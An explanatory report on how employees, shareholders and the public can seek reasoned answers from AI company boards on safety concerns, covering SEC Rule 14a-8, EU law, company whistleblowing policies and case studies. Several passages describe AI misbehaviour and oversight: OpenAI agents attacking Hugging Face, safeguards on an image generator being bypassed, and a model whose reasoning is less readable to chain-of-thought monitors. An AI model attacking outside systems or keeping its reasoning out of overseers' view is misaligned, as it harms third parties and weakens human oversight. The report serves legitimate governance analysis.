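This is a duty to answer, and a shareholder who thinks the reasons are wrong can go to court. But the company only has to explain why the rule lets it exclude the proposal, not whether the danger is real. If the company includes the proposal, the board usually publishes its arguments against it, so getting a proposal included may be the most reliable way to get a reasoned public answer from an American board.

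The vote is usually advisory. Delaware law gives directors the power to manage the business, so a proposal ordering them to make a particular business decision would generally be improper, and the company could exclude it for that reason. Shareholders therefore phrase their proposals as requests. The Council of Institutional Investors' *Letter to the SEC Regarding Rule 14a-8 Proposals*, from an association of pension funds and other large investors, calls them "almost always nonbinding".

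Companies often negotiate with shareholders before the vote. A shareholder may withdraw her proposal in return for a report, a policy change or a meeting with directors, which spares the company publicity and a possibly embarrassing result. The rule requires her to offer times to meet between 10 and 30 days after she files, but the company does not have to meet her. Some investors have asked the SEC for a two-week negotiation period after a company announces that it will exclude a proposal, according to EIN Presswire's *Petition on SEC Rule 14a-8 Reform*. Neither side would have to reach an agreement during that period.

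### The SEC's plan to abolish the rule

The SEC regards this bargaining as a reason to abolish the rule. It argues that high withdrawal rates show shareholders often file proposals to extract a compromise, according to Mondaq's *SEC Proposes Rescission Of Rule 14a-8* (2026). But it mainly argues that Congress never gave it the power to make the rule, because state law should decide what shareholders may vote on.

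For decades, a company that wanted to exclude a shareholder proposal could ask SEC staff to say informally whether they would object. The staff stopped answering most of these requests in November 2025 and stopped "entirely" in August 2026, according to Deloitte's *SEC Releases Updated Statement on Exclusion of Shareholder Proposals Under Rule 14a-8* (2026). On 16 September the SEC proposed to rescind Rule 14a-8 altogether. The rescission was still only a proposal in late November, when A&O Shearman's *Filling The Void* (2026) predicted that it would probably lead to litigation.

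The SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, said in July that the staff's withdrawal had not caused chaos, since exclusions had followed their usual pattern and shareholders had filed only six lawsuits over them, according to EIN Presswire's *SEC Chairman Signals Reassessment of Rule 14a-8 Regime* (2026). At Amazon, however, four of the twelve proposals the company tried to exclude in 2025 still reached a vote, compared with none of the seven it tried to exclude in 2026, according to Glass Lewis' *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026).

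If the SEC rescinds the rule, state law and each company's charter and bylaws will determine whether the company must include a shareholder's proposal in its voting materials. If they don't require it, a shareholder could still raise a permissible proposal at the meeting, but would generally have to prepare and send out her own voting materials (Mondaq, *SEC Proposes Rescinding The Federal Shareholder Proposal Rule*, 2026). Few people with $2,000 of shares could afford that. Microsoft has agreed to preserve shareholders' proposal rights through 2027 (Holloway, *Microsoft to preserve shareholder proposal rights through 2027*, 2026).

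### A vote on AI oversight at Alphabet

In June 2026, shareholders of Alphabet, Google's parent company, voted on a Canadian church pension plan's proposal to make the board's audit committee formally responsible for overseeing AI. The proposal, reproduced in PRI's *Formal Oversight of AI Development and Deployment at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)*, covered AI risks to the human rights of users and others, and asked the committee to discuss significant matters with the full board.

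The proposal received 3.73 per cent of the vote. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), an analysis by a financial data company, estimates that support was about 11.5 per cent excluding the special shares that carry ten votes each, most of which belong to insiders. Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, control 52.7 per cent of the votes, so no proposal can pass if both oppose it, but this one would have lost heavily even without the special shares.

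Alphabet's board replied that it already had technical expertise and had created a Risk and Compliance Committee in October 2025. According to the analysis, the proposal prompted the company to act before the vote. That seems doubtful, because the shareholders mentioned the committee's charter in their supporting statement, so the committee must have existed when they wrote it.

Google's employees have even less influence through their shares than these results suggest. Alphabet pays them in Class C stock, which carries no votes, so its owners cannot use it to qualify to file a proposal. Amazon's ordinary shares do carry votes, but a proposal there for an AI advisory council focused on workers received 0.001 per cent of the vote. Glass Lewis infers that investors are reluctant to override a board unless someone identifies a clear problem and a sensible solution.

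Proposals about specific harms can win more support. At Microsoft's 2025 meeting, more than 26 per cent of votes backed a proposal for a report on whether the company's checks prevent customers, including armed forces, from using its AI and cloud services to abuse human rights. Shareholders were due to vote on the subject again on 8 December 2026, according to Investor Advocates for Social Justice's *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026).

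### Europe's right to reasons and a meeting

The EU's Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive comes closest to giving the public a right to an answer. It requires very large companies to identify and address harm to human rights and the environment in their own operations, their subsidiaries and parts of their supply and distribution chains. Article 14 lets people complain to the company if they are affected or reasonably believe they might be. Their legitimate representatives can complain for them, and trade unions can complain for workers in the chain.

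The complainant is entitled to request appropriate follow-up. The company must tell her why it considers the complaint founded or unfounded and, if it is founded, what it has done or will do. If the harm is severe, she is also entitled to meet company representatives "at an appropriate level" to discuss it and possible remedies. The company does not have to bargain with her, and its representatives do not have to be directors.

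These rights do not apply yet. The original directive would have applied from 2027, but the EU postponed it in 2025 and again in February 2026. Member states now have until 26 July 2028 to write it into national law, and companies must comply from 26 July 2029, according to EAPIL's *EU Adopts Directive Amending the Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive* (2026).

The 2026 amendments also removed many companies from the directive's scope. It now covers an EU company only if the company has at least 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion in worldwide turnover (Noerr, *CSDDD amending directive published in the Official Journal of the European Union*, 2026). It covers a non-EU company with €1.5 billion in turnover within the EU, regardless of how many people the company employs.

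Alphabet should easily meet that test. Its revenue from Europe, the Middle East and Africa was $117.2 billion in 2025, according to *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting*, and the EU's share of that is almost certainly far above the threshold. The directive would also cover OpenAI and Anthropic if their EU turnover were high enough. It would not cover a European developer with a few hundred staff, no matter how dangerous its models were.

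It is less certain that the directive covers the danger described in the users' letter. The directive protects the right to life, but its rules on what happens after a sale cover distribution, transport and storage, and generally not how customers use a product. A developer could argue that an attack on a power station is a customer's misuse. The complainants could reply that testing and releasing a model are part of the developer's own operations. Courts will probably not settle this before the rules apply.

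If a company ignores a complaint, the complainant can take well-supported concerns to a national supervisory authority, which must tell her what it decided and why. The authority can fine the company. National law will largely determine whether she can also sue to obtain the reasons or meeting the company failed to provide, so the right may be stronger in some member states than in others.

### Complaints to a regulator under the AI Act

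Under Article 85 of the EU's AI Act, anyone with grounds to believe that someone has infringed the act can complain to the relevant market surveillance authority, a national regulator that checks products on sale. Complainants do not need to show that the infringement affected them. The authority must take complaints into account in its work, but the article does not require the company to reply to complainants.

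Article 89 gives downstream providers, which build their own AI systems on someone else's model, the right to complain about developers of general-purpose models, such as the ones behind chatbots. A hospital software company with a product built on the researcher's model could use this right, but an ordinary user of the chatbot could not. The complaint must set out the facts, the provisions the downstream provider thinks the developer broke, and why. The European Commission's AI Office can then demand information from the developer, which must answer the office, not the complainant.

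A regulator can impose penalties and obtain test results that a company would never show the public. Someone who mainly wants the danger dealt with may find this more useful than a polite letter from the company. But she may never learn whether her complaint made any difference.

### What the users' group could insist on

Suppose the users' letter reaches the board on 1 March 2027, the same day as the researcher's report. The model is due for release on 14 April. The users cannot require the company to reply, meet them or delay the release. Article 14 will not begin to apply until more than two years later.

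If the company offers the model in the EU, shareholders and members of the public can complain under Article 85 of the EU AI Act to a market surveillance authority, which must take the complaint into account. A business that has built a product on the company's models may also be able to complain to the AI Office. In California, SB 53 lets members of the public report critical safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services, but a failed test before release probably doesn't count as one.

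If the company is listed and one of the users has held enough shares for long enough, she can file a proposal on how the board oversees dangerous models. But companies usually set the deadline about four months before they send out their voting papers, so she would already have missed the deadline for a meeting in June 2027. Shareholders could vote on her proposal in June 2028 at the earliest, fourteen months after the release, and only if the company still has to include it, under the SEC's rule or for some other reason.

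The users should still send the letter to the directors by a method that records delivery. If someone uses the model to cut off a city's electricity, a resident injured in the blackout could use the letter as evidence of what the board knew, even if she had never heard of the users who wrote it.

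## What AI companies have promised, and whether the promises bind

Neither the researcher nor the users' group has a legal right to a reasoned answer before the release. A company can promise more than the law requires, and employees of AI companies have publicly asked for such promises since June 2024, when Hilton, Kokotajlo and colleagues published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Thirteen people signed the open letter, eleven of them current or former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind. Six withheld their names. The signatories argued that AI companies know far more about the risks than governments or the public do, and that confidentiality agreements stop employees from telling anyone except the company. They also thought ordinary whistleblower laws were too narrow, because those laws focus on illegal activity and many of the dangers involved nothing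 illegal.

The signatories asked companies to commit to four principles:

- to make no agreement that forbids criticism over risks, and not to punish critics by interfering with their vested equity or other benefits;
- to provide a verifiably anonymous way for current and former employees to take concerns to the board, to regulators and to a suitable independent organisation;
- to let employees raise concerns openly, including with the public, as long as they protect trade secrets;
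- not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

Under the second principle, an employee's letter would reach the directors, but they would not have to answer it. The fourth principle would put some pressure on them to reply. The signatories accepted that employees should first use an adequate anonymous process, once one exists, and go public only if it fails. If the board never replied, an employee could argue that the process had failed. The directors could respond that they had read the letter and disagreed with it, and the signatories did not define failure precisely enough to settle that dispute.

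OpenAI responded that it already had an anonymous "integrity hotline" and a safety committee led by directors, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). It had introduced the hotline two months before the letter. A company-run hotline does not meet the letter's request for a route to regulators and an independent body.

### What the policies promise

OpenAI now has the most detailed public policy of the five companies compared here. Its Raising Concerns Policy, dated 12 January 2026, separates misconduct from AI safety concerns. For misconduct, the company aims to acknowledge a report within two business days. It promises an update within 30 days, barring extenuating circumstances, and will share the outcome as far as privacy and the law allow.

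OpenAI promises less to someone who reports an AI safety concern. Its compliance team reviews the concern with experts and may decide that the right people are already dealing with it. Otherwise, the team may escalate it to senior leaders, a staff advisory group or the board's Safety and Security Committee, "as appropriate". The company says this review is not a formal investigation. It promises to tell the employee when the review is over, but sets no deadline and does not promise to share the decision.

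AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) praises the two-day and 30-day timelines without mentioning that OpenAI sets them out only for misconduct. It notes that the policy omits the monthly updates that SB 53 already requires OpenAI to give covered employees, and that employees who disagree with the result cannot appeal.

The researcher's choice of words could therefore determine what reply OpenAI would owe her under its own policy. The company lists non-compliance with its safety framework as an example of an AI safety concern, but it treats breaking the law, or intentionally breaking its safety policies, as misconduct. If she worked there and believed the company would knowingly break its framework and SB 53 by releasing a model, she would do better to write that than "I am worried about this model".

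In section 4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, Anthropic promises to tell its board about staff reports of possible breaches of the policy, but does not promise to reply to the person who made the report. Staff can report anonymously or under their own names. They can choose between the Responsible Scaling Officer, who implements the policy, and at least one executive who does not report to that officer. If the report concerns the officer, a director must be among the possible recipients. Anthropic promises to investigate promptly, document its findings and update the board every quarter on all reports, including unsubstantiated ones. It also promises to notify the board promptly of any substantiated report that involves a material safety risk.

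Anthropic also has a separate policy on reporting breaches and preventing retaliation, and the version it posted in March 2026 lets employees make informal inquiries about possible breaches. But as AIWI notes, that policy covers only non-compliance with the Responsible Scaling Policy, and the company handles other misconduct under policies it had not published. An employee who thinks a release complies with the Responsible Scaling Policy but is still dangerous has nothing to report under the non-compliance policy. Such cases may have become more common since February 2026, when Anthropic stopped specifying lists of controls for future models because it found them too rigid. It now asks for strong arguments that a model is safe, and it is harder for employees to show that an argument is weak than that someone skipped a required control.

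The other three companies have published much less. In January, AIWI found that Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had not published their whistleblowing policies. Google DeepMind had pointed to Google's public code of conduct and to internal policies when it answered a questionnaire for Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing policies* (2025). xAI said it had a non-public policy that applied only to its own employees, according to Future of Life Institute's *Survey Responses* (2025).

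| Company and subject | Who receives the report | Does it reach the board? | Does the company promise a reply? | By when? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, misconduct | Managers, compliance, HR, legal staff or the hotline, among others | The audit committee may hear of serious allegations | Acknowledgement, update and, within limits, the outcome | Two business days (an aim), then 30 days for the update |
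| OpenAI, AI safety | Compliance or the hotline, if ordinary discussion is not enough | "As appropriate" | Notice that the review has ended | No deadline |
| Anthropic, breach of its Responsible Scaling Policy | The responsible officer or another executive; a director if the report concerns the officer | Yes, quarterly, and promptly if substantiated and material | Not in the Responsible Scaling Policy | No deadline |
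| Google DeepMind | Channels under Google's code of conduct and internal policies | No public policy as of January 2026 | No public policy | No public policy |
| Meta | No public policy as of January 2026 | No public policy | No public policy | No public policy |
| xAI | Non-public policy, for its own employees | No public policy as of January 2026 | No public policy | No public policy |

### An evaluation of speak-up culture

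In December 2025, researchers at SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI companies' risk management, compared the safety frameworks of twelve companies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored them on 65 weighted criteria, including speak-up culture. Scores for each criterion ranged from 0 per cent, for no mention, to 100 per cent, and the researchers gave less credit for "may" than for "will". At least one researcher initially scored each part, and two others checked the scores for consistency.

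Anthropic and G42, an AI company from the United Arab Emirates, scored 90 per cent for speak-up culture. Microsoft and xAI scored 75 per cent and OpenAI 25 per cent. The researchers write that eight of the twelve companies scored 10 per cent or lower, but these five scored higher, so at most seven could have.

The main limit of the method is that the researchers scored only what companies wrote in their safety frameworks. OpenAI scored low although it already had a public whistleblowing policy that prohibited retaliation, because its framework did not include that commitment. The scores also measure promises, not behaviour. xAI scored well on speaking up, yet it had released its Grok 4 model without the documentation its framework promised. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (July 2026), which covers a wider range of evidence, gave xAI a failing grade overall.

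The researchers disclose that SaferAI had helped G42 write its framework. They assessed version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which has since reached version 3.4, and xAI issued new frameworks in December 2025 and June 2026. Most importantly, they never cite a promise to reply to the employee as a reason for a high score. They credited anonymous channels, protection from retaliation and, for G42, a promise to address reports promptly, all of which a company could provide without telling the employee anything.

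### The European code and outside evaluators

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, focuses more on whether reporting channels work. Companies can sign it to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories to its safety and security chapter promise to promote a healthy risk culture. The chapter's examples include anonymous surveys showing that staff feel comfortable raising concerns, internal channels that people use, and appropriate action on their reports. Another example is telling workers about the company's whistleblower policy every year and publishing it. The list ends in "and/or", so a signatory need not do everything on it, and replying to the employee is not among the examples.

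Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the whole of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. The European Commission's AI Office can ask a signatory how it meets the code's commitments, but the code gives employees no right to sue over them.

Outsiders find it hard to tell whether a company keeps promises like these. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, point out that even directors may not know whether staff are following the framework. They recommend independent reviews, partly because employees may tell a reviewer about problems they have not reported to senior managers, though they warn that some employees may censor themselves. Anthropic promises such a review roughly once a year, limited to whether it followed its procedures. The reviewer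 could check whether the company investigated the researcher's report and informed the board, but would not decide whether it reached the right conclusion.

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies let outside evaluators work inside them, and committed Anthropic to doing so. The news agency ANI reported that month that OpenAI's Sam Altman had pledged to match that commitment. In an undated update, Anthropic says it is giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. It says its talks with other organisations, including Hugging Face, are at an early stage. OpenAI does not appear to have announced a comparable team.

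In the earlier example, the researcher risked dismissal by showing her test results to a friend at an outside testing organisation. With an embedded evaluator, she could show them to an expert who understands the test and has permission to see them. But the evaluator has no duty to answer her and cannot stop the release. Telling only the evaluator also might not count as a protected report, so she should send the company the same report.

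### When a staff policy becomes a contract

If a company's policy promises an update within 30 days and the company sends nothing, the employee could argue that the policy was part of her employment contract. But AIWI writes that internal policies create enforceable rights only if they explicitly say so and the employment contract does not disclaim them, and that the usual at-will clauses preserve management's discretion.

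California law is somewhat more favorable to employees. Courts there can find an implied contract in an employer's written policies, practices and statements to staff. In Scott v. Pacific Gas & Electric (1995), two engineers sued over their demotions, and the California Supreme Court held that the company's personnel policies could create an enforceable promise not to demote them without good cause. The case is relevant here because it shows that an implied promise can cover something other than dismissal.

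In Guz v. Bechtel National (2000), the same court said that a disclaimer in a handbook does not automatically defeat an implied contract, though it counts against one. An at-will clause in a contract the employee signed usually does defeat an implied promise of job security. But such a clause is about how the job can end, so it does not conflict with a promise to send an update. A sentence stating that the policy creates no contractual rights would protect the company better. The main body of OpenAI's policy has no such sentence, though an employee's own contract might.

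The employee would still find a vague promise hard to enforce. A court can readily enforce "no later than 30 days", but it could do little with "as appropriate". Employers can also withdraw policies. In Asmus v. Pacific Bell (2000), managers sued after the telephone company ended a job-security policy it had promised to keep unless its business changed materially. The California Supreme Court held that an employer may end a policy of indefinite length after a reasonable time, if it gives reasonable notice and does not interfere with vested benefits. Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy four times between April and July 2026.

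The last difficulty is the remedy. Contract damages compensate for loss, and if a company never replies to an employee who keeps her job and salary, she has lost little that a court can measure in money. She could ask a judge to order a reply, but a lawsuit will rarely finish before a release six weeks away.

Such promises are more useful to an employee defending herself. Anthropic has promised not to use non-disparagement clauses to stop current or former employees from publicly raising safety concerns. If it sued a former researcher for criticising its safety record, she could argue that she had relied on that promise when she spoke. The promise would not necessarily excuse her for disclosing trade secrets.

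An employee may also have a fraud claim if false promises persuaded her to take the job. Andrew Lazar left New York for Los Angeles after Rykoff-Sexton, a food-service company, promised him secure employment while allegedly planning to eliminate his position. In Lazar v. Superior Court (1996), the California Supreme Court let him sue for fraud. A researcher could bring a similar claim if she turned down another employer because an AI company promised her that its board would answer every safety concern. She would have to prove that the company never intended to keep the promise and that she lost something by relying on it.

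### Safety frameworks and false statements under SB 53

SB 53 turns some of a large developer's promises into legal duties by requiring the company to comply with the safety framework it publishes. The framework must cover the company's risk thresholds, safeguards, use of outside assessors and the internal governance that ensures it carries out these processes. The company must review the framework at least once a year and, if it makes a material change, publish the new version and justify the change within 30 days. METR (2026) lists further duties, including a public report with each model release and reports every three months on risks from internal use.

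The company largely decides how demanding its framework is, and this rule binds it only to promises in that framework. Anthropic uses a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to satisfy SB 53, and describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. Stelling and colleagues scored the voluntary policy because they found it more comprehensive. If Anthropic failed to investigate a report as its Responsible Scaling Policy promises, it would not automatically violate SB 53. California's attorney general would have to find the same commitment in the compliance framework.

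He could still act if the company lied about it. SB 53 prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how they manage it. It also prohibits large developers from making such statements about their compliance with their frameworks. The first rule also covers statements made outside the framework, so a company could violate the act by falsely announcing that it had investigated every safety report from its staff.

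While considering the bill, legislators exempted good-faith statements that were reasonable under the circumstances and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis (2025). The exemption protects a company that honestly and reasonably believed its reporting system worked. A broken promise counts as a false statement only if the company never meant to keep it.

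Only the attorney general can seek these penalties, but the researcher can report to him a breach of the framework or a false statement about it. If she saved a copy of the company's announcement and a record of the date of her unanswered report, she would have most of the evidence he needs to open an inquiry.

### Promises to investors and customers

Securities law prohibits companies, listed or not, from misleading people who buy or sell their shares. The SEC can enforce this prohibition, and investors can sue if they relied on a false statement and lost money because of it. Investors must also show that the company knew the statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true. Employees who bought shares or exercised options may also be able to sue, but they would be suing as investors.

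Courts often dismiss claims over general promises of good conduct. Hewlett-Packard's chief executive, Mark Hurd, had publicly championed its code of ethics before he resigned in 2010 over breaches of its standards. Shareholders sued, and in 2017 the Ninth Circuit ruled against them because such a code is "inherently aspirational". A claim based on a promise to take every concern seriously would probably fail for the same reason.

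Specific claims about safety are riskier. After the Lion Air crash, Boeing said publicly that the 737 MAX was as safe as any airplane that had ever flown. The SEC alleged that Boeing already knew the plane's flight-control software posed a continuing safety problem. Boeing paid $200 million in 2022 to settle, without admitting or denying the findings. An AI company would take a similar risk if it told investors it had no unresolved safety warnings about a model while the researcher's letter remained unanswered.

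Consumer law can also apply to statements about how a company treats its workers. In Kasky v. Nike (2002), a Californian activist sued over Nike's public defence of conditions in its suppliers' factories. The California Supreme Court held that the statements were commercial speech, so the state's false advertising laws could apply to them. The case settled before a court decided whether the statements were false. Kasky had claimed no loss of his own, but since 2004 private plaintiffs have had to show one. A customer would therefore have to prove that she paid for a chatbot because of what its maker said about responding to employees' concerns, and few customers could truthfully claim that. The Federal Trade Commission and California's attorney general do not have to prove such a loss, though the commission would still have to show that the claim mattered to consumers.

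### Making a promise binding

A company could let employees enforce its promise by writing a deadline into their contracts and agreeing to pay a reasonable fixed sum if it misses the deadline. The fixed sum would largely solve the problem of proving a loss. The company could also include the promise in its SB 53 framework, as part of its internal governance, which would give the attorney general a way to enforce it.

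Suppose the framework in the example stated that, before approving a release, the board would send a reasoned answer to any covered employee who reported a failed threshold. If the directors knowingly approved the release on 14 April without answering the researcher, the attorney general could seek a penalty from the company. Shareholders could argue that the directors had deliberately made the company break the law. The researcher still could not collect the penalty or stop the release herself, but the directors would have a legal reason to answer her before they voted.

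## How AI companies have handled formal concerns

None of the five companies compared above has publicly promised its employees a reasoned answer from the board, so employees who report a danger depend largely on how the company chooses to treat them. For a few cases, there is enough public information to examine whether the concern reached the board, whether the directors considered it, and whether anyone answered it or negotiated over it. These cases are not a fair sample, because employees have little reason to publicise a concern that their company handled well, and boards almost never publish their discussions.

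### Shane Jones and Microsoft's image generator

Shane Jones, a software engineering manager at Microsoft, wrote to two boards in less than three months. In late 2023 he tested, in his own time, the Microsoft image generator later called Copilot Designer, which ran on OpenAI's DALL-E 3 model. He found ways around its safeguards and saw it produce violent and sexualised pictures from fairly innocent prompts. He reported this inside Microsoft, which referred him to OpenAI. In December he posted an open letter on LinkedIn asking OpenAI's directors to withdraw DALL-E 3. Jones says Microsoft's legal department then told him, through his manager, to delete the post. He deleted it and asked several times for a justification, but had not received one by the end of January 2024.

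By then he had also written to members of Congress, and OpenAI responded through the press. It said it had investigated his report as soon as it arrived on 1 December and found that his technique did not bypass its safety systems. OpenAI thus gave an outcome and a reason, but through its press office. Nothing public shows that its directors read his letter, which he posted less than a month after the crisis over Altman's dismissal.

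On 6 March 2024 Jones wrote to Microsoft's own board and to the chair of the Federal Trade Commission. He asked the board's environmental, social and public policy committee to examine decisions by the legal department and managers. He also asked for an independent review of how Microsoft handled reports of AI incidents. A spokesperson told CNBC that Microsoft was committed to addressing employees' concerns under its policies and had internal channels for them. Two days later CNBC found that Microsoft had begun blocking some of the prompts he had complained about.

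Jones published the letter, so Microsoft's directors very probably heard of it, but neither he nor the company appears to have published a reply from them or any evidence that the committee discussed it. The blocked prompts suggest that someone at Microsoft took his examples seriously, though the news coverage may have influenced the company more than the letter did. He had already met the managers responsible for the product, who would not withdraw it, and there is no sign that anyone offered him a compromise. Microsoft acted quickly on the pictures, which any journalist could check by entering the same prompts. His complaint about the reporting process needed the board's help, and the public record doesn't show whether he got it.

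### Pacing the Frontier

Jones asked directors for things they could decide, but the employees who signed Pacing the Frontier in July 2026 addressed the US government. They published the petition about a week after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist and some of Anthropic's co-founders, according to Gold's CNN report, *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*. The list kept growing after the launch, and Jasmine Wang, then at OpenAI, later counted 1,385 signatories besides herself. Of the total, 394 worked at OpenAI.

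OpenAI and Anthropic both responded, although nobody had asked them to. OpenAI told CNN that it agreed with potentially pacing AI development and hoped to contribute to work led by the US government. Anthropic said it was "glad to see broad agreement" on the need for tools to pace development, including the ability to slow it. Meta declined to comment, and Google did not immediately respond.

Neither statement answers a formal complaint, because the petition contained no facts about a particular model and no request to either company. Agreeing with it therefore committed them to very little. Neither company told CNN what would make it slow down, or when, and OpenAI's offer depended on the government acting first. If the researcher in the example asked her board to delay a release and the company announced that it welcomed the growing consensus on safety, she still would not know whether anyone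 had looked at her test.

Executives and founders were among the signatories, so the companies were also partly agreeing with their own leaders. One signatory, John Schulman, who co-founded OpenAI and later left, did ask for something a board could accept or refuse. He commented that he would like AI companies to start designing these mechanisms voluntarily, before the government got involved. The companies' statements to CNN did not address this.

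The directors of both companies must have known about the petition, but there is no public evidence that either board discussed it or that anyone negotiated over it. Senator Bernie Sanders later wrote to the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta telling them to pause development, and he cited the petition, according to The Next Web. He was demanding more than the employees who signed it, who had not asked for an immediate pause.

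### Warnings before the Hugging Face attack

Months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, two OpenAI employees emailed top executives to say they thought the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. According to *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, a New York Times report syndicated in DT Next, the executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could ship on time. The employees say no extra security measures followed.

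Strictly speaking, the executives did answer the employees whom The Times describes as ignored. They gave a reason for hurrying but did not explain why the monitoring was good enough. They presumably read the emails, since they replied to their substance, but The Times gives no indication that they forwarded the emails to the board. It also mentions no compromise, such as testing the less capable models on schedule and holding back the others until better monitoring was in place.

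Later evidence suggests that the two employees had found a real weakness. According to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI said in late October that its new monitors flagged the Hugging Face breach more than 30 hours ahead when it ran them on a replay of events. OpenAI presumably built those monitors with the attack in mind, so the replay probably overstates their effectiveness. It also doesn't prove that the measures the employees wanted would have been as effective.

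An OpenAI spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Times that the company took all security reports seriously and had internal channels for safety issues. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of security concerns its researchers had raised. It is unclear whether those researchers put their concerns in writing or whether the directors made the decision. The company was also under far more pressure by then than when the two employees wrote their emails, because it had suffered a public disaster and had already paused some training.

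People outside the company reported security problems too. They had an advantage over the users' group in the example because OpenAI, like many software companies, runs a bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws. Even so, they described a slow or irritable reception:

- In July researchers at the security company Hacktron told OpenAI that they had found a way into its systems. Its chief information security officer wrote that it was "pretty sad" they had gone to such lengths. He later apologised, and OpenAI paid them $6,500.
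- In September the Objective-See Foundation, a nonprofit, reported a flaw that could expose a ChatGPT user's private chats on a compromised device. Its report languished until one of its analysts contacted friends at OpenAI and the same security officer. OpenAI fixed the flaw and paid $500.

Both groups eventually got an answer without going to the board. This kind of procedure suits software flaws because an engineer can reproduce a flaw, fix it and close the report. There is no equally clear point at which to close a report arguing that a company tests its models too hastily.

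### Three researchers and a model that writes less down

OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang after months of argument inside the company about whether people would still be able to see how its models reason. Current AI models work through hard problems in writing before they answer. Researchers call this text the chain of thought and read it for signs that a model intends to cheat or deceive. The text may differ from the model's real reasoning, but investigators learned much of what they know about the Hugging Face attack from it.

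GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release in September 2026, needs to write out less of its reasoning. Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem* attributes this partly to a design called recurrent depth. An ordinary language model passes information forward through its layers once for each small piece of text it produces. Astra sends some of that information back through earlier layers before it writes anything, so more of its reasoning never appears in the text. OpenAI's documentation reports a "substantial decrease" in how well people can monitor its chain of thought. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, replied to critics that Astra's depth of computation was within a factor of two of the 2023 model GPT-4's, but said he was also worried about the trend.

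By August, Balesni and some colleagues had written a proposal for AI companies to agree not to build models whose chain of thought people cannot read. Balesni says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive while he still worked at the company, according to *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report syndicated by Hindustan Times. It is not publicly known whether the board ever considered it as a group.

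Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to investigate the Hugging Face attack. He had argued internally that METR would not get enough access. Wang co-led a programme on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

### Two accounts of the dismissals

On 1 September the technology news site The Information reported that Astra used a new technique that revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI investigated the leak. Its security staff called in several employees, including the three researchers, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. The staff found that some had used disappearing messages on Signal in chats with Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher whom METR had hired to help with its own investigation. About a week later OpenAI summoned the three to simultaneous meetings and dismissed them. The Journal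 first reported the dismissals on 1 October.

Each of them reports being given a different reason. Korbak says OpenAI told him the reason was how he had communicated with METR, which it was his job to do. Balesni says he was told on his exit call that he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations, with the implication that he had leaked company secrets. He had shared his proposal with Greenblatt, but says that OpenAI had authorised him to discuss it and that he had removed confidential details first. Wang says the only reason she heard was that she had opened an executive's email. She says OpenAI had given her access to the inbox for recruiting and had not removed that access when she asked, and that when she opened a sensitive message by mistake, she told the executive within minutes.

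All three deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company, and Greenblatt denies leaking any to The Information. They also say they never received a written explanation of what sensitive information they had allegedly mishandled. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, an NPR report, quotes Korbak as writing about his own case that "nothing was put in writing".

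OpenAI maintains that the three broke clear rules on handling sensitive information and that it did not fire them for raising safety concerns. According to Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, the company described a pattern of misconduct involving several violations. It told NPR that each of them had broken its policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. A spokeswoman told the Journal that OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals. She said the company did not object to Wang's access to the inbox in itself.

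OpenAI's longest statement came from its "research leaders" on 9 October, and ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026) reproduces it in full. They wrote that a thorough investigation had found a significant breach of trust beyond anything the three researchers had described. They praised the researchers' work and willingness to challenge ideas. They also wrote that OpenAI forgives good-faith mistakes, has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns and generally keeps employment matters private.

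Outsiders cannot easily tell which account is right. The researchers have replied specifically to the allegations they know about, but OpenAI says there is more that it has not described. An innocent company might keep quiet to protect its former employees' privacy or on its lawyers' advice, but a company that had punished its critics would, as Understanding AI points out, have a strong incentive not to admit it. Both accounts could also be partly true, since a company can have a real rule against unapproved messaging apps and enforce it most strictly against people who annoy its executives.

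The lack of a written explanation is easier to judge. The blog thezvi notes that OpenAI did not claim in its statement to have told the three what the further breach was. If it did not tell them, they had no chance to correct a mistake, and their former colleagues cannot tell which conduct to avoid. OpenAI could have explained the breach in a short private letter to each of them without revealing anything to the public.

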